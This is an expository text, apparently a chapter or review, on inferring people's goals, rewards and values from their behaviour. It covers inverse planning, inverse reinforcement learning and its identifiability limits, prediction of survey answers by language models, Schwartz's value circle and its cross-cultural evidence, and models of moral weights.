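A goal is more probable if it was plausible to begin with and would have made the observed actions likely. Beliefs can enter the calculation in the same way. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it.

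Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of shoppers like Ben want anchovies and 80% want tuna. They mistake one can for the other 10% of the time, and they always take the can they believe holds what they want.

| Ben wants | He reads the label | Prior probability | He takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchovies | Correctly | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | Anchovies |
| Anchovies | Wrongly | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | Tuna |
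| Tuna | Correctly | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Tuna |
| Tuna | Wrongly | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | Anchovies |

Only the first and last rows fit what Ben did, and they add up to 0.26. The probability that he wants anchovies is therefore 0.18 / 0.26, or 69%. If the observer has heard that Ben hates anchovies, the initial probability that he wants them might fall from 20% to 2%. The two rows then become 0.018 and 0.098, and the probability that he picked up the wrong can is 84%.

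More observations sometimes correct a misleading prior. If Ben takes anchovies again the next week but doesn't want them, he must have misread the label twice. If his errors are independent, the probability that he wants anchovies rises from 16% to 62%. But suppose the shop keeps its anchovies under a sign for tuna, and Ben gives the cans unopened to a food bank. He would then make the same mistake every week, and the observer would learn no more from a hundred purchases than from one. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a general version of this. If two possible worlds produce the same observations but call for different actions, any method that relies on those observations has at least a 50% chance of error in one of the two worlds, however much data it has.

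### Comparing the model with human observers

Baker and colleagues tested whether people infer goals in this way. Sixteen participants watched short animations of a dot moving across a 17-by-9 grid towards one of three letters. The experimenters told them that each dot was an intelligent alien with a goal. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each letter was to be the alien's goal. There were 99 different animations.

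The researchers compared these ratings with four models. In the simplest, the alien has one fixed goal. In the second it can change its goal, and in the third it can visit another place on the way. The fourth is a rule of thumb that assumes the alien is heading for whatever it has just moved towards.

| Model | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 |
| Goal that can change | 0.97 |
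| Goal with a stop on the way | 0.93 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model because most paths pointed clearly at one letter throughout. Their predictions differed in trials where the wall had a gap. In some of these, the alien went around the wall, although going through the gap would have been faster if it were heading for letter B. Its next few moves fitted A and B equally well. Participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as we would expect if they were considering what a sensible alien would have done earlier. The rule of thumb rated the two about equal. If the alien then turned sharply towards B, participants switched to B at once, whereas the fixed-goal model kept favouring A.

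This is good evidence that people treat others as roughly efficient planners whose goals can change, but not that their inferences are correct, because the test compared the model with people's guesses rather than with anyone's real goals. The participants also knew that there were only three candidates and could see all of them. According to Cushman, later studies extended the method to beliefs, by blocking the walker's view of some of the goals, and to how much people care about one another. An observer of the nurse would first have to decide which goals to consider, because Bayes' rule can't add a goal that is missing from the list.

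### Learning rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a *reward function*, which gives a number for every action in every situation, rather than a goal from a short list of destinations. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. Researchers usually simplify the problem by assuming that reward is a weighted sum of features. For a driver choosing a route, the features might be minutes of travel, tolls and kilometres of motorway.

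A widely used version finds the weights by repeated correction. The program guesses a set of weights, computes how a noisy but sensible driver with those weights would behave, and compares the result with what drivers did:

new weight = old weight + α × (feature total in real routes − feature total in the model's routes)

If real routes average 2 km of motorway and the model's routes average 5 km, the program lowers the weight on motorway. It stops when the averages match. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues fitted such a model to taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, and it correctly predicted nearly 80% of routes outside the data used to fit it. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate travellers' trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

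Economists separately developed almost the same mathematics to predict how people would respond to policies no government had tried. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Danish car owners that estimated their preferences under very high taxes on new cars. It then simulated lower taxes on cars and higher taxes on petrol, and found that most Danes would be better off.

The traditions interpret the noise in people's choices differently. Suppose a driver takes a slow coastal road one day in ten. In an economist's model, the driver saw something the researcher couldn't, such as good weather, so the choice was right for that day. An early Bayesian version of inverse reinforcement learning treats the detour as a mistake, and other versions assume that the driver values variety in itself. All of these models can fit the same record of trips. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research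 on travel, concludes that predicting behaviour well is not enough to show what a learned reward means. If a model leaves something out, the reward it estimates may also reflect people's beliefs or the constraints on them. For example, drivers who avoid a bridge because they wrongly think it is closed would seem to dislike bridges.

### What a complete record of choices leaves open

Behaviour doesn't determine a person's rewards, even if the person plans perfectly and the observer knows every choice they would make. Suppose a woman can walk to work through a park or along a street. Entering the park is worth 2 to her and walking on to work is worth 3, a total of 5. The street route is worth 4, so she walks through the park. A second woman values the street route the same, but gets 7 from entering the park and −2 from leaving it for work. Her total for the park is also 5, so she makes the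 same choice.

There are infinitely many such alternatives. An observer can choose any function h that gives a number to each state and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ h(s′) p(s′ | s, a) − h(s)

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Each step adds the number for the state it leads to and subtracts the number for the state it leaves, so these changes cancel along the route. In the example, γ is 1, and h is 5 for the park and 0 everywhere else.

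The difference matters when the world changes. If someone locks the park's far gate and the park becomes a dead end, the first woman gets 2 from the park and chooses the street. The second gets 7 and chooses the park. An observer who had picked the wrong reward function would get this walk wrong, despite having predicted every earlier one correctly.

Recent theoretical work confirms and generalizes this limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that it holds no matter how rich the data are. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from models with a finite list of states and actions to continuous ones. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that when several people respond to one another's choices, one fixed pair of strategies can be insufficient to recover the exact reward. Its method therefore aims only for a reward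 that would lead to roughly the same responses.

Some added assumptions and observations make it easier to infer the rewards. Watching the same person in a second environment, where actions have sufficiently different results, can determine the rewards up to a constant. In the example, an observer could tell the two women apart by watching them on one day when the gate is locked. Researchers can also assume the reward of one action in every state. In a study of people who read serial fiction online, the researchers set the reward for quitting at zero and inferred the other rewards from there. Rawat and Rust warn that if such an assumption is wrong, the model will still fit the behaviour perfectly, but its rewards will be false. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead assumes that the true reward has a simple structure, for example that it is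 zero almost everywhere.

It also matters how far the person has already learned what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer who assumes only that this viewer's average regret shrinks towards zero can find out which option is best, but not how much better it is than the others. The observer can recover the rewards themselves, up to a fixed total, by making the stronger assumption that the viewer's estimates approach the truth at a certain rate and that the viewer picks each option with a probability that depends on its estimated reward in a known way. The size of the viewer's mistakes then reveals how close the options are in reward.

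### Telling values from mistakes

All these results depend on the observer knowing how the person gets from rewards to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They split a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and errors. The pair fits if p(R) is the observed behaviour. For any reward function, some planner makes the pair fit. Ben's purchase illustrates this.

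| Planner | Reward for anchovies |
|---|---|
| Takes what Ben likes best | +1 |
| Takes what Ben likes least | −1 |
| Takes anchovies whatever Ben likes | 0 |

More data can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. An assistant trying to serve that person could go badly wrong, because whatever it did, its shortfall would be at least half the worst possible shortfall under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

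Armstrong and Mindermann showed that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when theories fit equally well, doesn't solve the problem. They measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of the behaviour alone. The pair in the third row of the table is little more than that description plus an instruction to ignore rewards, so it is among the simplest explanations available.

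The true explanation is probably longer. It would have to specify, for example, how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. Their result about opposite values does not depend on it. If p and R fit someone's behaviour, so does the reward function −R combined with a planner that reverses every reward before acting. Reversing both adds almost nothing to the length of the program. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a person who competently pursues what they want from one who consistently pursues the opposite.

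There is a technical loophole, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could invent a language that expresses the true explanation in a single symbol, but only by already knowing that explanation. A more promising response is to examine how the person reasons. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who read the steps of her reasoning could tell which was hers, but only if they knew what each step referred to.

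People do judge each other's values and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable goal or an error, and that they did not get these from observation alone. For Ben, one might be that a grimace at the first bite means he took the wrong can. These assumptions vary somewhat. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational.

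The theorem rules out inferring values from behaviour without such assumptions, but a researcher can make some and test them. The usual assumption is that people choose somewhat randomly but favour better options. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on what happens when this assumption is false. Given enough data, an observer who makes it will still work out the best course of action, as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other. The three-year-olds who kept pointing at the larger tray of treats, and so received the smaller one, do not meet this condition. In tasks with continuous movements, even tiny errors in the assumptions about how a person plans can lead to enormous errors in the inferred rewards.

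Schwarzer and colleagues train a neural network to infer rewards from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known, instead of assuming a planner. The network came close to the best possible score on an earlier test with flawed planners, and it worked on simulated robot tasks even when the demonstrations were poor. The training examples must show the same kind of behaviour that the network will later be used on. Researchers can get such examples by assigning people tasks, but no comparable set exists for the values people live by, because there is no group of people whose true values are known.

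### Inferring values from other values

De Font-Reaulx starts from a different gap in the evidence. He values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never found one there, so none of his actions show this value. People care about many outcomes they will never have a chance to act on, including unprecedented disasters. He calls predicting these values from a limited sample the *value generalization problem*.

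Many researchers think the problem is very hard because human values follow no simple principle. De Font-Reaulx disagrees, and points out that people solve it all the time. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin but is sure that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either. He can infer this because the cousin presumably values health, and a scorpion threatens it. In his view, most of what people value is instrumental to something they value more fundamentally, so an observer who knows the fundamental values and the person's beliefs can work out the others. He proposes this formula for the value of an outcome o:

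V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

The term r(o) is the intrinsic value of o, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the outcomes that o affects. Impact is the difference that o makes to the expected value of one of them:

Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

The sign ¬ means "not", and the probabilities are the person's own. His example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine. Suppose she gives flu a value of −100 and no flu a value of 0. She thinks her risk of flu is 5% with the vaccine and 20% without it. If vaccination has no intrinsic value for her, then

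V(vaccinated) = [(−100 × 0.05) + (0 × 0.95)] − [(−100 × 0.20) + (0 × 0.80)] = −5 + 20 = +15

If she dislikes injections enough to make r(vaccinated) = −4, the total is 11 and she still gets vaccinated. If she is already immune, the vaccine changes nothing and inherits a value of 0. The probabilities have to describe what vaccination would cause. People who get vaccinated may also wash their hands more, and the benefit of handwashing should not count toward the vaccine's value.

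The formula needs a correction before it can handle longer chains. By the same calculation, *not* being vaccinated is worth −15. Suppose Miriam can get the vaccine only by booking an appointment, and booking guarantees it. The formula then values booking at 15 − (−15) = 30, twice as much as the vaccination it leads to. But booking only reduces her expected loss from 20 to 5, so it should be worth 15. Counting the absence of an instrumental outcome as 0 corrects the error without changing the rest of the argument.

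De Font-Reaulx argues that utility functions hide these connections. A utility function can show that Miriam ranks being vaccinated above not being vaccinated, but not that she does so *because* of the flu. He adds that inverse reinforcement learning might infer from her clinic visit that she finds vaccination rewarding in itself. This criticism applies only to systems that leave the flu out of their model. Inverse reinforcement learning already separates reward from learned value, and a system that tracked illness could attach the reward to staying well. One visit still wouldn't reveal which reward was hers, since +15 for the vaccine and −100 for the flu lead to the same choice. A changed environment would help here too, because someone who wanted only to avoid the flu would stay at home if this year's vaccine didn't work.

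The argument works best for outcomes that threaten something almost everyone values. It explains how an observer could predict that people would hate a new kind of catastrophe, the case that matters most to de Font-Reaulx because he is writing about powerful AI systems. It is weaker for much of his own list of things people value, which includes fast cars, freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and goals for Liverpool. An observer who knows that Macron's cousin values health still cannot tell which football team the cousin supports. The formula allows every outcome its own intrinsic value r(o), and any number of these can be nonzero. If thousands were, an observer could learn many of them and still be unable to predict the next. De Font-Reaulx cites evidence for a common currency in the brain to support his argument, but that evidence concerns how people combine values, not how many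 things they value for their own sake.

Finding the intrinsic values raises the same problem as Ben's anchovies, because the observer has to infer both a goal and a belief. Miriam may get the vaccine to avoid the flu, to protect her grandmother or to satisfy her employer, and each explanation combines a different goal with a belief about what the vaccine will achieve. The belief may be false, as when someone smokes because they think it is harmless. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for such a person.

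### Predicting a person's unseen answers

If a person's values are connected, some of them should predict others. *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?* (Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, politics, trust, work and ethics. The study used 253 questions and the answers of about 93,000 people. For each of 800 of these people, language models received up to 200 of the person's answers and predicted 39 others. The task had a broad version, which merged similar answers, and a fine version, which kept degrees of agreement separate.

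| Method | Broad answers correct | Fine answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45% | 28% |
| Most common answer among all respondents | 65% | 49% |
| GPT-4o, knowing nothing about the person | 55% | 33% |
| GPT-4o, knowing only demographic facts | 60% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, knowing 200 answers | 63% | 36% |
| Most common answer among the most similar respondents | 74% | 59% |
| Small language model trained for the task | 74% | 60% |

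GPT-4o predicted better when it saw a person's answers, but it did worse than always guessing the most popular reply. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about language models in general. The comparison with similar respondents is more informative because it doesn't depend on the abilities of one model. Knowing a person's other answers raised accuracy from 65% to 74% on the broad version and from 49% to 59% on the fine one. This means values are connected, but even with 200 answers, about a quarter of the broad predictions were wrong. Some of those errors may come from careless or changeable answers, which no method could predict.

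The connections were much stronger in some areas than in others. With 200 answers, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 37% to 73% on religious values and from 54% to 72% on trust, but stayed at 58% on economic values. The result for religion is less impressive than it looks, because the 200 answers covered nearly all the remaining questions and so would have included others about religion. It takes little insight into how someone's values fit together to guess that a person who believes in God also believes in an afterlife.

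The similar-respondents method did about as well as the trained model, even though it only matches people by their answers and uses no information about why they hold a view. This complicates de Font-Reaulx's argument. People can hold two values together because one serves the other, but also because they picked up both from their culture, as Millidge suggested for political opinions. De Font-Reaulx expects statistical methods to fail for unprecedented outcomes, because there are no similar cases to copy. The survey can't test that, since thousands of people had already answered every question in it.

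## Values as a small set of broad life goals

Inverse planning can only identify goals that are already on its list. The World Values Survey study found that some of a person's answers predict others, but it did not explain why. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz offers both a list and an explanation. In his theory, people in every culture recognise the same ten or so broad goals and differ mainly in how they rank them. Two values tend to go together when one action can serve both, and to conflict when serving one gets in the way of the other. Questionnaires from dozens of countries fit this pattern well. They are weaker evidence that opposite values conflict, because the usual scoring method makes people's ratings look more opposed than they were.

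### From a list to a circle

Earlier psychologists mostly catalogued values. Gordon Allport and Philip Vernon proposed six types in 1931. Milton Rokeach's 1973 list had 18 "terminal" values (desired end states, such as equality) and 18 "instrumental" values (desired ways of behaving, such as honesty). According to Oyserman, researchers used Rokeach's scale to document differences between classes, races and age groups in many countries. But a catalogue gives no reason to stop at 36 values, or to expect that someone who cares about equality also cares about peace. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2022) call such lists more or less arbitrary.

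In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz derives values from three requirements of human life: the biological needs of individuals, the demands of coordinated social interaction, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for example, comes from the demands of interaction and group survival, because people can't live together unless they restrain impulses that hurt others. Self-direction comes from the individual's need for mastery and from the need for some independence in dealings with others.

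| Basic value | Goal | Larger group | Later division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | Openness to change | Thought; action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | Openness to change | None |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | Between openness to change and self-enhancement | None |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement | None |
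| Power | Control over people and resources | Self-enhancement | Dominance; resources |
| Security | Safety and stability of self and society | Conservation | Personal; societal |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking rules | Conservation | Rules; interpersonal |
| Tradition | Respect for cultural and religious customs | Conservation | None |
| Benevolence | Welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence | Caring; dependability |
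| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | Self-transcendence | Concern for all; nature; tolerance |

These values form a circle in the order of the table, with universalism next to self-direction. Neighbours are compatible because the same action can serve both. For example, success at work usually brings authority over others, so it serves both achievement and power. Defying a boss serves self-direction and stimulation but goes against conformity. Achievement and benevolence are on opposite sides because pursuing one's own success tends to leave less room for helping others. The nurse's choice between a promotion and her father fits this pattern, although running a ward might also have let her do more for her patients. How much two values conflict therefore depends partly on the available options.

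Schwartz and Cieciuch compare the circle to a colour wheel, on which each colour shades into the next. Researchers can therefore divide it into four, ten or more segments to suit their purpose. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (2012), Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues proposed nineteen values. They divided six of the original values and added two on the borders between larger groups. *Face*, the wish to protect one's public image, lies between power and security, and *humility* lies between conformity and the self-transcendence values. Finer divisions can explain more. In a study in Italy, Spain and Germany, people who valued the security of society were much more likely to think immigration had bad consequences, but valuing personal security made no difference.

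The list may still leave something out. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, object that lists drawn up by theorists depend on the theorists' preconceptions. An alternative is to collect value words from dictionaries, have people rate them, and group them statistically. As a partial check on the existing list, Schwartz reports that researchers in 18 countries added values they thought the survey had missed, and each addition correlated as expected with one of the existing ten. This is reassuring, but the later discovery of gaps for two more values, face and humility, suggests that the check was not very sensitive.

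### From answers to a map

The oldest of Schwartz's questionnaires, the Schwartz Value Survey, asks people to rate 57 abstract values, such as "equality", as guiding principles in their lives. It worked less well with teenagers and people with less education. The newer Portrait Values Questionnaires describe people instead. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, gives the examples "It is important to her to have a good time" for hedonism and "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" for conformity. Respondents rate how similar each person is to them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The questionnaires never use the word "values", and respondents don't need to have thought about their own in the abstract.

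People use such scales differently. Suppose Ines and Tom give these average ratings to the portraits for four values:

| Value | Ines's rating | Minus her average of 5 | Tom's rating | Minus his average of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 6 | +1 | 4 | +1 |
| Self-direction | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Security | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Power | 4 | −1 | 2 | −1 |

Ines and Tom both give a 4, she to power and he to benevolence, though power is her lowest priority and benevolence is his highest. Subtracting each person's own average from their scores, which researchers call *centring*, makes their profiles identical. Schwartz favours centred scores for most purposes because people act on trade-offs between values, which depend on how important each value is relative to the others. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, cite research in which up to 53% of people had no single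 dominant value.

Researchers next calculate the correlation between every pair of values across all respondents. If people who score power highly also tend to score achievement highly, the correlation is positive. A technique called *multidimensional scaling* then turns the correlations into a flat map, with strongly correlated values close together and weakly or negatively correlated ones far apart. A statistic called *stress* measures how badly the distances on the map match the correlations, with 0 for a perfect match. The usual version of the technique doesn't require the values to form a circle, and it doesn't use the meanings of the words.

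Researchers use some judgement in the final step, when they draw boundaries between values on a map of individual questionnaire items. Schwartz and colleagues allowed the boundaries to bend. They counted a value with three items as distinct if they could connect its items while enclosing no more than one item from another value.

### How well the circle fits across cultures

Schwartz's first large test, published in 1992, surveyed mainly teachers and students in 20 countries. Oyserman reports that the values mostly grouped and opposed one another as expected, except in China. By 2012 the research covered 82 countries, according to *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012).

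Researchers first tested the nineteen-value version on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. On average, 17.8 of the 19 values formed distinct regions on each sample's map. The researchers had first dropped nine of the 57 items because they fitted the model poorly, which would have improved this result. They had also started the mapping program from the predicted circle, but a standard starting layout gave very similar maps. The main surprise was that benevolence and universalism had changed places, with benevolence next to self-direction in nearly every sample and universalism closer to humility and conformity. *Applying the refined values theory to past data* (2013) also found several of the finer divisions in answers that 7,352 people in 13 countries had given to an earlier questionnaire.

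Schwartz and Cieciuch ran a much larger test with a revised questionnaire, on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. When they pooled the groups with equal weight, all nineteen values appeared in the predicted order. However, Schwartz had apparently revised the prediction after the 2012 results, since the later paper lists benevolence next to self-direction. The match therefore shows that the new order holds up in fresh data, but the original theory had not predicted that placement of benevolence.

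They then compared each group's map with the pooled map using Tucker's phi, a similarity measure that equals 1 for a perfect match. Researchers usually count scores above 0.90 as a match and scores below 0.85 as a mismatch. The horizontal dimension mainly separates values concerned with oneself, such as stimulation, from those concerned with others, such as tradition. All 49 groups matched on it, with an average score of 0.96. The vertical dimension mainly separates values concerned with growth, such as self-direction, from those concerned with self-protection, such as security. The average score on it was 0.93, and 40 groups matched, but Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85.

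The fit on the vertical dimension was better in more developed countries, with a correlation of 0.48 between phi and the United Nations' Human Development Index. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that prosperity gives people more freedom to pursue growth, and so more reason to distinguish it from safety. The portraits may also suit some populations better than others. Most of the groups were convenience samples, many of them students, which makes it hard to tell.

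The choice of questionnaire also matters a great deal. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite a similar analysis of ten values in 53 samples of teachers who had completed the older Schwartz Value Survey. The average match was only 0.53, compared with 0.95 for the new questionnaire. The number of samples in which all ten values formed separate regions varies just as widely:

| Questionnaire | Samples | All ten values separate | At least eight separate, with two neighbours mixed |
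|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz Value Survey | 49 | 30% | 76% |
| Portrait questionnaire, 40 items | 97 | 44% | 88% |
| Portrait questionnaire, 21 items | 71 | 79% | 96% |
| Revised portrait questionnaire, 57 items | 90 | 80% | 92% |

The 21-item version did well partly because its samples were large and came from relatively rich countries. The mixing of neighbouring values is consistent with the theory, in which they shade into each other, but it leaves little reason to divide them into exactly ten. The evidence for the broad arrangement is much stronger, since the values fell into the four larger groups in every sample of the 2012 study.

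Priorities were also broadly similar across the 49 groups. In most of them, benevolence, self-direction and concern for all people ranked near the top, and both kinds of power ranked at the bottom. However, the data were not suitable for comparing average scores between countries.

### What subtracting the average does

Centring makes each person's scores add up to zero, so a high score on one value has to be balanced by low scores on others. This creates negative correlations even when the original ratings are unrelated. Suppose ten ratings are independent and each has variance σ². If m is a person's average rating, then for any two values i and j

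covariance of (xᵢ − m) and (xⱼ − m) = 0 − σ²/10 − σ²/10 + σ²/10 = −σ²/10

variance of (xᵢ − m) = σ² − 2σ²/10 + σ²/10 = 9σ²/10

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives a correlation of −1/9, or about −0.11. Real ratings aren't independent, but the average correlation after centring must still be close to −1/9 if the centred scores vary about equally.

The artificial correlation could explain some of the opposition between values but not their order around the circle. It is the same for every pair, so it can't explain why power is opposite universalism rather than next to it. Ten equally related values might still form a rough ring when placed on a flat map, but their order would change at random from one sample to the next.

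Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, compared maps from raw and centred ratings in six samples. For each, they made one map without constraints and one that forced the values onto a perfect circle. Lower stress means that a map fits the data better.

| Sample | Raw correlations above zero | Stress of free map, raw / centred | Stress of perfect circle, raw / centred |
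|---|---|---|---|
| 327 British psychology students | 100% | 0.078 / 0.128 | 0.195 / 0.155 |
| 69 British students | 89% | 0.074 / 0.086 | 0.165 / 0.106 |
| 2,261 British residents | 96% | 0.053 / 0.059 | 0.082 / 0.070 |
| 151 American adults | 76% | 0.039 / 0.046 | 0.076 / 0.059 |
| 75 Iranian students | 89% | 0.096 / 0.139 | 0.229 / 0.153 |
| 54,673 adults in 29 European countries | 98% | 0.038 / 0.039 | 0.101 / 0.045 |

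The circular arrangement appeared in every sample with both raw and centred ratings. Centring made it rounder, as the last column shows. The 2012 maps of nineteen values also used raw answers.

In the European sample, the raw ratings showed almost no negative correlation between values. The average correlation between two values was 0.27 and the lowest was −0.04. People who rated power higher than others did were therefore hardly any less likely to rate helping others highly. They only rated it lower relative to their other values. Whether a study centres the ratings can affect its conclusions. In a meta-analysis that Borg and Bardi cite, the correlation between valuing power and having an agreeable personality was −0.57 in studies that centred them and −0.25 in studies that didn't.

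Raw ratings don't provide a neutral zero either. Some people tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire puts to them, which raises every correlation and could hide a real conflict between values. Asking people to choose between values avoids this, and Bilsky, Gollan and colleagues used computerised paired comparisons for this reason in *On the relative importance of personal values*. But if each comparison has one winner, ten values produce 45 wins for every person, so the scores again have a fixed total and the same baseline correlation of −1/9.

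A better test uses the raw ratings to place people and values in one space, where each person is closest to the values they rate highest. *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?* (Borg, Bardi and Schwartz, 2015) had introduced this test with centred ratings, because correlations across a population may not describe any one person's priorities. If the circle describes individuals, someone close to achievement should be far from benevolence. Two dimensions were enough to represent the centred ratings, and the values formed a circle.

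Borg and Bardi repeated the analysis with raw ratings and needed a third dimension. The values still lay almost entirely in a flat plane, with only 3.5% of their variance outside it on average, and the four larger groups were always in the predicted positions. A person's distance from the plane closely tracked their average rating, so the circle and the general level of people's ratings seem to be separate features of the data.

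It remains unclear what the general level of a person's ratings means. Borg and Bardi think people with high averages may be more guided by values in general. In the European sample, such people were somewhat more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22) and positive feelings about themselves (0.24). A habit of agreeing with statements would produce the same result, since people also answered these questions by rating statements. Rudnev (2021), in *Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values*, concluded that researchers had not established a single explanation of the general level, and that results can be biased whether or not researchers centre the ratings.

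The theory also predicts that if a trait goes with one value, its correlations with the others should fall steadily in both directions around the circle. Borg and Bardi's raw correlations with religiousness show this pattern. They were calculated without subtracting an average, so centring cannot have produced it. The correlations are highest for tradition (0.33) and lowest for hedonism (−0.10). In one direction they fall through benevolence and universalism (both 0.09), self-direction (−0.03) and stimulation (−0.07). In the other they fall through conformity (0.16), security (0.15), and power and achievement (both 0.02).

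### Moral foundations theory as a rival

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph's moral foundations theory covers only moral values. Its original list has five: care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and purity. Oyserman links such values to evolution, which would have favoured people who avoided disease and harm. The theory doesn't arrange its values in a circle, and caring more about one doesn't imply caring less about another.

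Much of the two theories' content overlaps. Care and fairness resemble benevolence and universalism, loyalty resembles the dependability part of benevolence, and respect for authority resembles conformity and tradition. But the five foundations include nothing like achievement, stimulation or hedonism. They could explain why the nurse would have felt it was wrong to leave her father, but not why the promotion tempted her. Schwartz's theory therefore has an advantage in predicting choices between moral and personal goals, based on content alone.

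Purity is a better test of the two theories because it has no obvious place among Schwartz's values. Oyserman suggests that security can mean purity and sanctity in some groups, and Schwartz's older questionnaires counted cleanliness as part of personal security. Researchers could give the same people each theory's questionnaire and ask them to judge disgusting but harmless acts. If purity appeared next to security or tradition on the map and predicted these judgements no better than they did, Schwartz's circle would be enough. If purity predicted the judgements well among people who cared little about safety or custom, that would favour a separate foundation.

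A broader test is how an attitude's correlations with values vary around the circle. Schwartz's theory predicts a single peak, as with religiousness. Separate foundations could produce two, for example if an attitude correlated strongly with both fairness and respect for authority but not with the benevolence values between them. One such case would be weak evidence against the theory, because Schwartz treats exceptions as signs that several motives are at work. Double peaks on many issues and in many countries would make it hard to argue that a single circle organises moral values.

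## Moral values as weights, rules and imagined agreements

Two people can both rank benevolence above every other value in Schwartz's circle and still disagree about how many strangers' welfare should outweigh one parent's. Cognitive scientists have built several models of how people settle conflicts between different people's interests. The simplest represents a person's moral values as weights on other people's welfare. Other models add rules, which people test by imagining what would happen if everyone felt free to act the same way, and agreements, which people imagine the affected parties would accept. Experiments support parts of these models, but often for only some participants. All the models assume that a single number can represent how well off each person is.

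### Counting other people's welfare

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, start with an agent who cares only about her own welfare. Her utility in an outcome s is U⁰(s), the welfare she gets from it. An agent with moral concerns also counts what other people get:

U¹ᵢ(s) = (1 − cᵢ)U⁰ᵢ(s) + cᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼU⁰ⱼ(s)

Here i is the agent and j is each other person in turn. The number c, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about others in general, and aᵢⱼ sets how much she cares about person j. The formula is recursive, meaning it can be applied to its own results. If U² is built from everyone's U¹, for example, she cares about her father's friends because he does.

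Nobody could store a separate number for every person they might meet, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose that people derive these numbers from weights on six principles: self, kin, in-group, all people, direct reciprocity (towards friends and others who return favours) and indirect reciprocity (towards members of a wider cooperative community).

aᵢⱼ = φᵢⱼ + Σₚ wₚ fₚ(i, j)

The weight on principle p is wₚ, and fₚ is 1 if the relationship holds between the two people and 0 if it doesn't. The term φ covers any personal feeling that the principles leave out, and c is 1 minus the weight on self. In this model, a person's *moral theory* is their set of weights.

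Suppose the nurse gives a weight of 0.4 to herself, 0.3 to kin, 0.1 to her in-group, 0.1 to all people and 0.05 to each kind of reciprocity. One evening she can either drive her father to an appointment or cover a shift that would help four patients she has never met. Everyone she helps gains 10 units of welfare, and she gains nothing herself. Her father is a relative, a member of her in-group and a person, so his number is 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. The patients come from outside her group, so theirs is 0.1. Leaving reciprocity aside,

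helping her father = 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.0

helping four patients = 0.6 × 0.1 × 10 × 4 = 2.4

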